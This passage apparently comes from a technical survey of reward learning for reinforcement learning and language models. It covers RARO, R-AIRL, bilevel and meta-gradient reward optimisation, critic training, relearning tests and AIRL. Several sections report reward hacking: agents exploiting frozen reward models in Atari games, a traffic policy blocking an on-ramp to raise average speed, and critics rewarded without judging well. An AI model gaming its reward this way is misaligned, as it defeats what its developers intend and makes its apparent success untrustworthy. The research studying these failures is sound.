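| Reinforcement learning, rewarded by the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not possible |

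SFT had the same questions and expert answers as RARO, but the researchers didn't match the amount of computation. They trained the 7-billion-parameter SFT model on 8 processors and the RARO model on 32. The method in the third row is a closer match because it used the same hardware and reinforcement learning settings as RARO.

The SFT baseline on DeepMath could also have been stronger. The dataset includes worked reasoning that a developer could train on directly, but the researchers removed it for every method because RARO isn't designed to use it. On Countdown, SFT taught the policy to answer immediately, so its accuracy stayed at 40.7% however many tokens it could use. RARO's accuracy was lower with 256 tokens, at 33.1%, but reached 61.3% with 4,096. In one example, the RARO policy failed 19 times before finding 48/(19 − (11 + 6)), and wrongly called 36 "too low" along the way.

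On DeepMath, the expert answer provides the same information a checker uses, and the critic can declare a tie whenever the two answers match. The checker gave better results, and a RARO step took 32% longer. The poems are therefore a better test of what RARO adds. A win rate of 25% is a large improvement, but GPT-5 was the only judge, and the policy's and critic's rewards both swung up and down during training.

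Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smallest model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% with a critic that judged single answers, to 38.6% without ties, and to 35.4% without the old answers. The standard deviations were about 1.9 points and don't include variation between training runs, so the effect of ties is uncertain. No test used a frozen critic, so the results don't measure the benefit of keeping it up to date.

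### Rewards at three levels of detail

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. A classifier trained to separate expert text from policy text might learn only to recognise the expert's style. The paper's method, R-AIRL, therefore treats a policy's solution as a good example if its final answer matches the expert's, and as a bad one otherwise. The bad examples also include expert solutions with deliberately added errors.

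The classifier can score only the last token of a solution (sparse), one token in every 15 (interval), or every token (dense). In all three cases, the researchers averaged the scores over the solution and gave all its tokens the same advantage, so even the dense reward never gave the policy step-level credit.

They compared these rewards with SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with human-written solutions:

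| Training method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| Outcome reward from a checker | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

The researchers ran the same tests on medical questions and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the sparse reward beat SFT in seven, the interval reward in six and the dense reward in four. The sparse reward's four wins outside GSM8K were by 0.4 to 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's poor results to classification errors on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier.

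SFT and R-AIRL used the same demonstrations, but R-AIRL needed more computation because it sampled eight solutions to each problem and updated the classifier three times for every policy update.

Much of the gain came from matching final answers rather than from comparing the policy's reasoning with the expert's. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 31% when the classifier learned only to separate expert solutions from policy ones, and 56% when it used answer matches. Adding deliberate errors made little further difference to the policy. If the expert's final answers are available and correct, a program can compare them with the policy's and provide the reward. This reward produced a better policy than R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

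The learned reward is more useful after training, when there is no expert answer to compare with. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the weak policy that scored 38.4% in the table, and most gains were under 5 points. On samples from SFT policies, taking the most common answer also worked well with more samples, and weighting each answer's vote by its reward worked best.

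To test whether the rewards could locate errors, the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and guessed that the error was where the reward fell most sharply. With Llama, the guess from the dense reward was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The interval reward's best result was 86% within seven tokens, compared with 56% by chance. The classifier had trained on solutions with the same kinds of added error, so this test is easier than finding a policy's natural mistakes.

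### Adding preferences to demonstrations

In the usual chatbot pipeline, demonstrations set the policy's starting point and preferences determine the reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both:

$$\max_\phi\; w\,L_{\text{demo}}(\pi_\phi)+L_{\text{pref}}(r_\phi)$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$ under a KL penalty. $L_{\text{demo}}$ is the log-likelihood that this policy gives to the demonstrations, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the log-likelihood of the preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model. The weight $w$ reflects the relative size of the two datasets. With $w=0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the method reduces to fitting a reward model to preferences and then training a policy on it.

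The gradient of the first term is the maximum-entropy gradient, so it needs fresh rollouts. The second term uses only the stored comparisons. Demonstrations provide extra evidence about what people want when comparisons are few, and comparisons can show exactly where acceptable behaviour ends, which demonstrations rarely do. Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on language models and simulated robots, especially when one dataset was much smaller or worse than the other.

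### Why the detour through a reward can help

In the three-answer example, IRL ended with a policy that gave the answers in the expert's proportions. SFT could have reached the same policy without a reward model or any rollouts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why, with preference data, training a policy on a reward model usually works better than fitting the policy directly to the labels. This is surprising because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it was fitted to, and the policy's own samples add none.

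The paper proves that the two approaches can be equivalent. Suppose every candidate reward is the log-probability that some candidate policy gives to an answer, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose log-probabilities fit the labels best. Fitting a reward model then gives $r=\log\hat\pi$. If training adds a bonus for varied answers, the best policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}=\hat\pi$, so training finds the same policy as direct fitting. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and no reference policy, though a similar result holds with a reference policy under further conditions.

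The researchers then compared the two approaches on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia language models. Both started from the same model and used the same human labels, loss function and hyperparameters. As in Tang and colleagues' comparison, the offline method trained directly on the labelled pairs, while the online method used them to fit a reward model that labelled new pairs. Each new pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 sampled summaries of a post. The researchers measured win rates against human summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, over three random seeds.

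| Training method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online, from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, after one offline pass | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online policy trained from the starting model took as many gradient steps as the policy trained with one offline pass, and the online policy trained after an offline pass took as many as the policy trained with two. The gap therefore can't be due to extra gradient steps, but the online method did use more computation to fit the reward model and sample summaries.

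The explanation that held up best in the paper's tests is that judging outputs can be easier to learn than generating them. A simple rule might recognise a good summary even if writing one is complicated. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the labels may be enough to learn a good reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that reward model, which rules out most of the policies that would be possible candidates when fitting a policy directly to the labels.

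The best evidence for this is that when a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 25 summaries and a reward model picked one, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did nearly as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Using a larger policy did improve the results.

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. The researchers tried to create that situation in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, so that writing one involves almost no planning. The offline policy won 21.9% of comparisons and the online policy 23.2%. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The offline policy scored 0.354 and the online policy 0.352, while a second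 offline pass gave 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave any method little room to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

RARO's results fit the same pattern. Checking a Countdown answer takes simple arithmetic, while judging a DeepMath answer can require solving the problem. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, RARO came within 3.3 points of training with a checker on Countdown, but fell 9.6 points short of it on DeepMath.

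## Optimising the reward model for the policy it produces

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward whose best policy behaves like an expert. A developer who can measure how well a policy performs can instead judge a reward model by the performance of the policy trained on it. The reward model's scores then don't have to agree with any label or demonstration, as long as training on them produces a good policy.

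### Two nested problems

Let $\eta$ be the reward model's parameters, $\theta$ the policy's parameters, and $J_\eta(\theta)$ the policy's expected return under the learned reward. The bilevel problem is

$$\max_\eta\;F\big(\theta^*(\eta),\eta\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\theta^*(\eta)=\arg\max_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

The inner problem trains a policy on the learned reward, and the outer objective $F$ scores the result. $F$ can be the policy's true return, written $J(\theta)$ without a subscript, or how well the reward model predicts people's choices between pairs of the policy's rollouts. In the second case, $F$ also depends directly on $\eta$, because the reward model makes the predictions.

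Singh, Lewis and Barto posed a problem of this kind in 2009 and solved it by exhaustive search, which works only for tiny reward models. With six parameters and ten possible values for each, the search would take a million training runs.

### The one-step meta-gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoid the search by adjusting the reward model after every policy update. The policy first takes one step of size $\alpha$ on the learned reward:

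$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

The true return of the new policy, $J(\theta')$, depends on $\eta$ only through $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta')=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')$$

The meta-gradient is the product of two factors. The first is how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and the second is how a small change in the policy would affect the true return. The reward model takes a small step along the meta-gradient before the policy's next update.

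With REINFORCE, the first factor is easy to compute. The policy update multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the learned rewards that followed, so

$$\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}=\alpha\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big(\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\Big)^{\!\top}$$

Suppose a policy chooses action 1 with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$ and action 2 otherwise. The true rewards are 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are $\eta$ and 0. The expected learned return is $\eta p$, so the update gives $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\eta\,p(1-p)$. The new policy's true return is $p'=\sigma(\theta')$, and the meta-gradient is

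$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\eta}=p'(1-p')\cdot\alpha\,p(1-p)$$

With $\theta=0$, $\eta=0$ and $\alpha=1$, both probabilities are 0.5 and the meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Other values of $\eta$ give:

| Learned reward for action 1 | True return after one update | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.0615 |
| 10 | 0.924 | 0.0175 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.0017 |

The meta-gradient is positive for every $\eta$, so training keeps increasing the learned reward, even past the true value of 1. A reward model fitted to the true rewards would stop at 1. The learned reward serves to train the policy, and its size doesn't estimate how good the action is. Zheng and colleagues keep their learned reward between −1 and 1.

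The second factor should come from new rollouts by the updated policy, which would double the data each step needs. They instead reuse the old rollouts and reweight each action by how much more probable it has become. This leaves a bias, because the same random actions enter both factors. If each update in the example used a single sampled action, the average meta-gradient would be 0.125, twice the correct value. The excess shrinks as the batch grows. With a batch of 32, the size they used for policy updates in their robot experiments, it would be about 3% in this example.

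### Adding a learned reward to the true one

In most of their experiments, the policy trained on the true reward plus a multiple of the learned one, while the reward model trained only on the true return. On 15 Atari games, they compared this with A2C, the same policy-gradient method trained on the game score alone. They ran each method five times per game, for 50 million steps per run. The learned reward helped on all 15 games, and on nine the gain was more than 10% on a scale adjusted for human scores.

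However, the comparison gave the learned reward an advantage. On each game, the researchers tried six weights for it and four values of another setting and reported the best results, while A2C kept its default settings. Even if all 24 combinations worked equally well, the best measured average would tend to be about two standard errors above the rest. A second baseline added a constant bonus for every step the policy survived. The researchers chose the size of the bonus on two games and used it on all 15. The learned reward did better than this baseline on 13 of them.

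The tests on five simulated robots were fairer because the researchers used the same settings for every robot. They also made the task harder by giving the true reward only once every 20 steps, while the learned reward came at every step. Averaged over ten random seeds, the learned reward improved on PPO, another policy-gradient method, for four robots and did worse for Ant. It also beat a survival bonus tuned for each robot on four of the five and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

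Another version trained the policy on the learned reward alone. The results were similar to those from using both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward must have captured more about the task than a survival bonus, which alone could not have taught the robots to move forward. The reward model was still trained on true returns.

### Rewards for a whole training run

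Exploration may lower the return of the next policy but raise the return of much later ones, and the one-step meta-gradient accounts only for the next policy. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) therefore optimises the reward model for the true return over a lifetime, meaning a whole training run that starts from a random policy. Each lifetime has a new task from the same family, and only the reward model carries over. The policy trains on the learned reward alone. The reward model is a recurrent network, so its scores can depend on everything that has happened in the lifetime so far, including the true rewards.

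One of their tasks, Random ABC, puts the policy in a small room with three objects for a lifetime of 50 episodes. Reaching an object earns its reward and ends the episode. At the start of each lifetime, A gets a random reward between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Ignoring discounting, going to C every time earns an average of 12.5 per lifetime, while trying A and C once each and then repeating the better one earns an average of 19.25. But the expected reward for a first visit is 0 for A and 0.25 for C, so an objective that covered only one episode would discourage trying A.

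New policies trained on the learned reward came close to this strategy. The learned reward was high for visiting A and C in the first few episodes and then for returning to the better one. In another task, A and C swapped rewards every 250 episodes. The learned reward for the better object turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the policy's choices more random and helped it adapt quickly. In a third task, the policy had to pick up a key before it could open a box. Policies trained on the true reward never learned to open one, while those trained on the learned reward explored nearly optimally.

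Performance dropped when the researchers restricted the reward model to the current step. Replacing the lifetime return with the episode return also hurt performance on three of the four tasks. The exception was a search for a hidden goal in a set of empty rooms.

The baselines in these tests included the true reward alone and two kinds of exploration bonus, none of which used anything from earlier lifetimes. The reward model had already received 200,000 updates, each averaged over 64 parallel lifetimes. The results show that a reward can store knowledge about a family of tasks, but the baselines were not set up to learn it.

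### Why not train on the true return

If the true return is available, a developer could train the policy on it directly. In the two-action example, a learned reward adds nothing, because the policy update with $\eta=1$ is the same as with the true reward, and a larger $\eta$ is equivalent to a larger step size.

A learned reward can help more when the true reward arrives late, as in the robot experiments. It is trained on the same returns, so it can't add information about the task, but it can use earlier rollouts to score each step. PPO already learns to predict returns, which serves a similar purpose, so experiments are needed to measure any further benefit.

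The other reason is that a learned reward can be reused to train different policies. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with RL², which carries a recurrent policy over from one lifetime to the next, so both methods could learn from earlier lifetimes. RL² did better when the actions stayed the same, because its policy could already move around, while the learned reward had to train a random policy from the beginning. The researchers then swapped left with right and up with down in Random ABC. The carried-over policy did badly, but the reward could still train new policies, because it scored changes in the state rather than the actions themselves. The reward also worked for policies with four additional diagonal moves and for policies trained by Q-learning, a different algorithm.

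In many applications, the developer has no true return and must derive the outer objective from a limited number of human judgements.

### Credit across many updates

A reward given early in training changes the first policy update, which changes the rollouts and updates that follow. To find that reward's effect on the final policy, the algorithm has to trace it through every update in between.

Each update multiplies the influence of earlier ones by a factor that depends on the curvature of the inner objective. If the factor is 1.1, then after 100 updates the influence of the first has grown about 13,800 times, and so has any noise in it. If the factor is 0.9, almost none of that influence remains. Real policies have many parameters and the factors change during training, so the influence can explode in some directions while vanishing in others.

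Memory is another limit. Tracing the influence backwards requires the policy's parameters at every update, which the algorithm must either store or recompute. For a language model with 7 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one copy takes 14 gigabytes and 1,000 copies take 14 terabytes, before counting anything else the calculation needs.

Zheng and colleagues cut the chain after five policy updates. In Random ABC, each update used four steps, so the chain covered 20 steps of a lifetime of up to 500. In the task with the key, it covered 80 steps of up to 500,000. To compensate, they trained a second network to predict the true return for the rest of the lifetime. This prediction accounts for the long-term results of an action, such as finding out that A is valuable. It does not capture a reward's influence on the policy more than five updates later, so the meta-gradient remains biased.

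### Preferences as the outer objective

When people compare pairs of the policy's own rollouts, the outer problem is to minimise the average loss $\ell_\eta(d_1,d_2)$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the rollouts and $\ell_\eta$ is usually the Bradley–Terry loss. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta\ell_\eta(d_1,d_2)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\eta(d_1,d_2)\sum_{(s,a)\in d_1,d_2}\nabla_\eta\log\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s)\Big]$$

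Here $\pi^*_\eta$ is the best policy for the current reward. The first part is the gradient of ordinary preference fitting on fresh rollouts. The second accounts for how the reward affects which rollouts the policy produces. Minimising the loss makes rollouts in badly predicted pairs less likely.

However, rollouts that are easy to compare aren't necessarily good. Suppose every rollout is either good or bad, and people always prefer a good rollout to a bad one and choose at random between two of the same kind. If the reward model scores good rollouts $g$ higher than bad ones, and training includes a bonus of weight 1 for varied behaviour, the best policy produces a good rollout with probability $\sigma(g)$.

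| Gap in score | Good rollouts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.540 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.684 |

The loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.2, even though the policy then produces a bad rollout 23% of the time. A better policy produces more pairs in which both rollouts are good, and the choice between two good rollouts is random, so it can't be predicted. Ordinary fitting on a fixed set of pairs would keep widening the gap, which improves the policy here. An outer objective that measured how often the policy's rollouts beat those of a fixed policy would also avoid the problem.

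### Gradients without tracing every update

Several methods replace the long chain of updates with a formula for how the best policy changes when the reward does. The resulting gradient of the outer objective is called a hypergradient. The classical approach uses implicit differentiation. At the best policy, the gradient of the inner objective is zero, and it has to remain zero when $\eta$ changes slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

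$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\eta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J_\eta\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\eta}J_\eta$$

The Hessian, $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J_\eta$, is the matrix of second derivatives. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, it has 100 million entries. Software can work with it without storing every entry, but still has to solve a large system of equations at each outer step. *PARL* uses this approach.

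The formula also requires the best policy to change smoothly with the reward. In the two-action example, always choosing action 1 is best for any positive $\eta$, always choosing action 2 is best for any negative $\eta$, and every policy is equally good at zero. The best policy is therefore constant except at zero, where it jumps. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy's choices, makes the change smooth. If the bonus has weight $\tau$, the best policy has $\theta^*=\eta/\tau$, whose derivative with respect to $\eta$ is $1/\tau$.

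*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* avoids the Hessian by optimising reward and policy together, with a penalty if the policy isn't the best one for the reward:

$$\max_{\eta,\theta}\;F(\theta,\eta)-\lambda\Big[\max_{\vartheta}J_\eta(\vartheta)-J_\eta(\theta)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the policy's shortfall in learned return. If $F$ varies by at most 1, a penalty weight of $\lambda=100$ guarantees that the solution's shortfall is at most 0.01. The upper bound on the number of updates grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, so greater precision takes longer.

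The penalty's gradient with respect to the reward parameters compares rollouts from the policy $\theta$ with rollouts from a nearly optimal policy for the current reward, much as in inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm has to train this second policy before each outer step. The convergence proof assumes smooth objectives. The gradient is well defined if the best policy is unique, which a suitable regulariser such as the entropy bonus guarantees.

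Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, use the entropy bonus to obtain an exact formula with only first derivatives. The best policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q^*/\tau}$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return after an action, including the bonus for later steps. This means that

$$\nabla_\eta\log\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s)=\frac{\nabla_\eta Q^*(s,a)-\nabla_\eta V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

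where $V^*$ is the value of the state before the action. Both gradients on the right are expected sums of $\nabla_\eta r_\eta$ over future steps, so the algorithm can estimate them by running the policy. The theory covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and policies that can represent the exact optimum.

A neural network usually can't represent it exactly. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) extend the formula to neural-network policies and to continuous states and actions. They prove that the data needed to reduce the average squared outer gradient to $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for the earlier penalty-based method in *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*.

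But if the networks are too limited, some error remains no matter how much data the algorithm collects. A small outer gradient also doesn't guarantee a good reward, since the algorithm may have stopped at a poor local optimum.

The proof also assumes that the inner objective has a large gradient whenever the policy is far from optimal. This assumption can easily fail in reinforcement learning. In the two-action example without an entropy bonus, if $\eta=1$ and the policy picks action 1 only 0.1% of the time, it misses 99.9% of the possible return, but its gradient is only 0.001. Saxena and colleagues rule out such extreme policies by bounding the log-probabilities. Their algorithm never computes the Hessian, but the proof requires it to be invertible at the solution.

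### Equal numbers of labels

Some experiments compare these methods with ordinary preference fitting. *Principled Penalty-based Methods* tested its algorithm on three Atari games against the method of Christiano and colleagues, which also refits its reward model on the policy's new rollouts. The penalty method scored higher on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. On Seaquest, final scores were similar, but it trained more steadily.

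Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in which every preference-based method collected 3,000 labelled pairs on each task. The scores below are true returns averaged over five random seeds. The last column contains the scores for SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the true reward.

| Task | Ordinary fitting, refitted | Penalty method | Yang and colleagues' method | True reward |
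|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 | 6,798 | 8,460 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 562 | 651 | 747 | 891 |
| Space Invaders | 484 | 554 | 596 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,467 | 4,023 | 4,284 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,389 | 2,258 | 2,996 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,456 | 2,799 | 2,812 | 2,208 |

Their method beat ordinary fitting on all six tasks, by 15% to 38%. Every method used the same number of pairs and collected them during training, so neither extra labels nor fresh rollouts can easily explain the difference. But some of the gaps are uncertain. On Hopper, the standard deviation for ordinary fitting was about 457, larger than the gap of 356. SAC did better than their method on five of the six tasks and scored 52% higher on Walker2d, although the paper describes the two as on a par.

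On BeamRider, the bilevel method produced a better policy, but its reward model predicted only about 54% of preferences correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with about 85% for the ordinary reward model. Agreement with preferences was the outer objective, so the method did badly on what it was meant to optimise, which makes the better policy harder to explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second part of the gradient searches for rewards that lead to better policies. But that part only makes badly predicted pairs less common, which doesn't have to improve the policy. Running the same algorithm without that part would show how much it contributes.

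Meta-Reward-Net (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses a different outer objective. The inner step trains a Q-function, a network that predicts returns, on the learned reward. The outer step adjusts the reward so that the Q-function's predictions agree better with the labelled preferences. The method can therefore reuse old labelled pairs. The researchers reported that it outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated robots, most clearly when labels were scarce.

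All these experiments used games or simulated robots, with policies far smaller than a modern language model. They don't show whether hypergradients remain accurate and practical to compute for a model that large.

### Critics judged by the next attempt

A language model can also improve its answer after reading feedback, without any change to its parameters, so researchers can train an evaluator on the results of its feedback without differentiating through a policy update. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for programming. The critic reads a problem and a draft program and writes a critique. A separate, frozen model then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward if the revised version passes its tests.

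If $c$ is a critique of draft $y$ for problem $x$, and $R$ is 1 when the revision passes and 0 otherwise, the critic's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

where $\eta$ now stands for the critic's parameters. This is ordinary REINFORCE. The revising model and the tests can be black boxes, so the method avoids both the Hessian and the long chain of updates. The researchers reported higher pass rates with the model used in training and also with stronger ones.

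The reward is still noisy because it depends on one random revision. Suppose a useful critique leads to a correct program 60% of the time and a useless one 40% of the time. If each gets one revision, the useful critique scores higher in 36% of cases, the useless one scores higher in 16%, and they tie in 48%. More revisions per critique would reduce the noise but take more computation. Applying the leave-one-out baseline to several critiques of the same draft also helps.

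A critic can earn this reward without becoming a good judge. If the draft is already correct and the revising model ignores a false complaint, the final program passes and the critic is still rewarded. Similarly, in *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi and colleagues found that rewarding critics only for the revised answers made their feedback more helpful but left them poor at judging whether an answer was right. They therefore trained the critic first to judge answers correctly, and then to write feedback that improved them.

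## Whether a reward learned alongside one policy can train another

Like a critic, a reward model can help one policy learn even if its scores are not accurate in general, and it may then fail to train another policy. In the relearning test, researchers check for this by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring that policy's performance under the true reward.

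### Why a good policy doesn't show that the reward is right

A policy that trains alongside a reward model learns from a series of versions of that model, and it keeps much of what it learned from the earlier ones. By the end, the reward model only has to be accurate for behaviour close to what the policy now does.

Suppose an early reward model scores a simulated robot 0 for kicking on its back, 3 for a slow run and 8 for a fast run. The policy learns to run fast, so most later labels compare one fast run with another. After several refits, the score for kicking has drifted up to 5, while the other two haven't changed. The original policy still runs fast, because that still scores highest. But a new policy starts on its back and may never get up, because it would have to learn the slow run before the fast one, and the slow run now scores less than kicking.

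McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a pattern like this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They generated the preferences from the task's true reward, with some randomness. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, labelled over 50 rounds. They varied the policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, which gave it between about 20,000 and 160,000 steps between rounds. They ran reward learning ten times for each setting, then trained five new policies on each frozen reward, using the same algorithm as before.

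More training raised the original policy's return but lowered the new policies' returns. A developer who judged the reward by the original policy's return would therefore have picked the worst setting for training new policies.

Every setting used the same number of labels, so the number can't explain the result, but the labelled clips differed. In an example run with 8 million steps, they were concentrated on behaviour with a high true reward, while in one with 1 million steps they covered the whole range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and had too few labels on the transition from bad running to good. They didn't test this directly, for example by adding clips of poor running to the 8-million-step dataset. If they are right, using fresh labels helps the reward model learn about the current policy's behaviour but leaves fewer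 labels for the behaviour of a policy early in training.

### Mistakes in places the first policy avoided

The same researchers studied a simpler task in which they could inspect the reward for every state. An agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inner room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original policy trained alongside the same reward. The original policies performed about the same either way, so this difference could not be detected from their returns.

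The original policies spent most of their time in the inner room, so the reward networks had few labels from the outer room and sometimes mistakenly gave its cells very high scores. Averaging shrinks the mistakes that the networks don't share, so an outer cell was less likely to score higher than the inner room.

Longer training of the original policy didn't always hurt relearning. In a 10-by-10 grid with one rewarding corner, the new policies did slightly better than the originals, however long the originals had trained. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and true rewards were simple, and that ensembles or shorter training of the original policy may not help at a larger scale.

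In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues ran a relearning test on nine Atari games. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained while the reward model was still learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the reward model's score rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The researchers saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen rewards. During ordinary training, the annotator could label an exploit as soon as it became common.

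The new start may not have caused these failures, because any policy, including the original one, might eventually exploit a reward that never changes. Training the original policy further on the frozen reward would help separate the two explanations.

### Repairing a handwritten reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, got better results by learning only part of the reward. A person writes a rough reward, $r_{\text{hand}}$, and the method learns a correction, $g$:

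$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and an annotator compares its rollouts with those of a reference policy. The method then refits $g$ to all the comparisons so far. If the handwritten reward already ranks a pair correctly, the loss keeps $g$ close to zero on both rollouts. If the ranking is wrong, the loss keeps $g$ close to zero only on the preferred rollout, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the other one.

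One task was to control a fleet of self-driving cars. The handwritten reward was average speed, and the policy learned to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join the motorway. Lowering the score for blocking the ramp fixes the problem without changing the rest of the reward.

The researchers generated the preferences from each task's true reward. They then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, with three random seeds for each. The new policies were close to optimal on all three tasks. Training them for longer than the policies used in reward learning gave the same or better results for traffic control and pandemic restrictions, but performance on insulin dosing eventually got worse.

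Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This is harder to apply when the new policy uses a different algorithm, because a more efficient algorithm may find the same exploit in fewer steps.

The handwritten part may have helped because it gives reasonable scores to behaviour that no label covers. But the researchers ran this test only on repaired rewards. Running it on rewards learned from scratch for the same three tasks would show whether the repair made the difference.

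### Rewards that survive a change of environment

A reward may also have to work in a new environment. Suppose a robot in a maze reaches its goal by turning right at a junction. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Another reward gives 1 for turning right, −1 for turning back afterwards, and 0 at the goal. Both give the same total for reaching the goal, so they train the same policy. If someone then blocks the right-hand corridor and opens a route on the left, a robot trained on the second reward still turns right, into a dead end.

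The second reward is a shaped version of the first. Shaping adds the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the original maze, $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi$ is 1 in the right-hand corridor and 0 everywhere else. Shaping never changes which policy is best, so we can't tell from an expert's demonstrations which shaped version is the true reward. But a learned reward that depends on the state and action can encode the original maze's layout. When the layout changes, that reward is no longer a shaped version of the true one, and training on it may not produce the best policy.

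Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to separate the two parts. They write the learned function in AIRL's classifier as

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)$$

where $g$ now stands for a reward that depends only on the state, and $h$ absorbs the shaping. After training, the developer keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if three assumptions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, and each action must have a predictable effect. The environment must also connect its states closely enough. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must join every pair of states.

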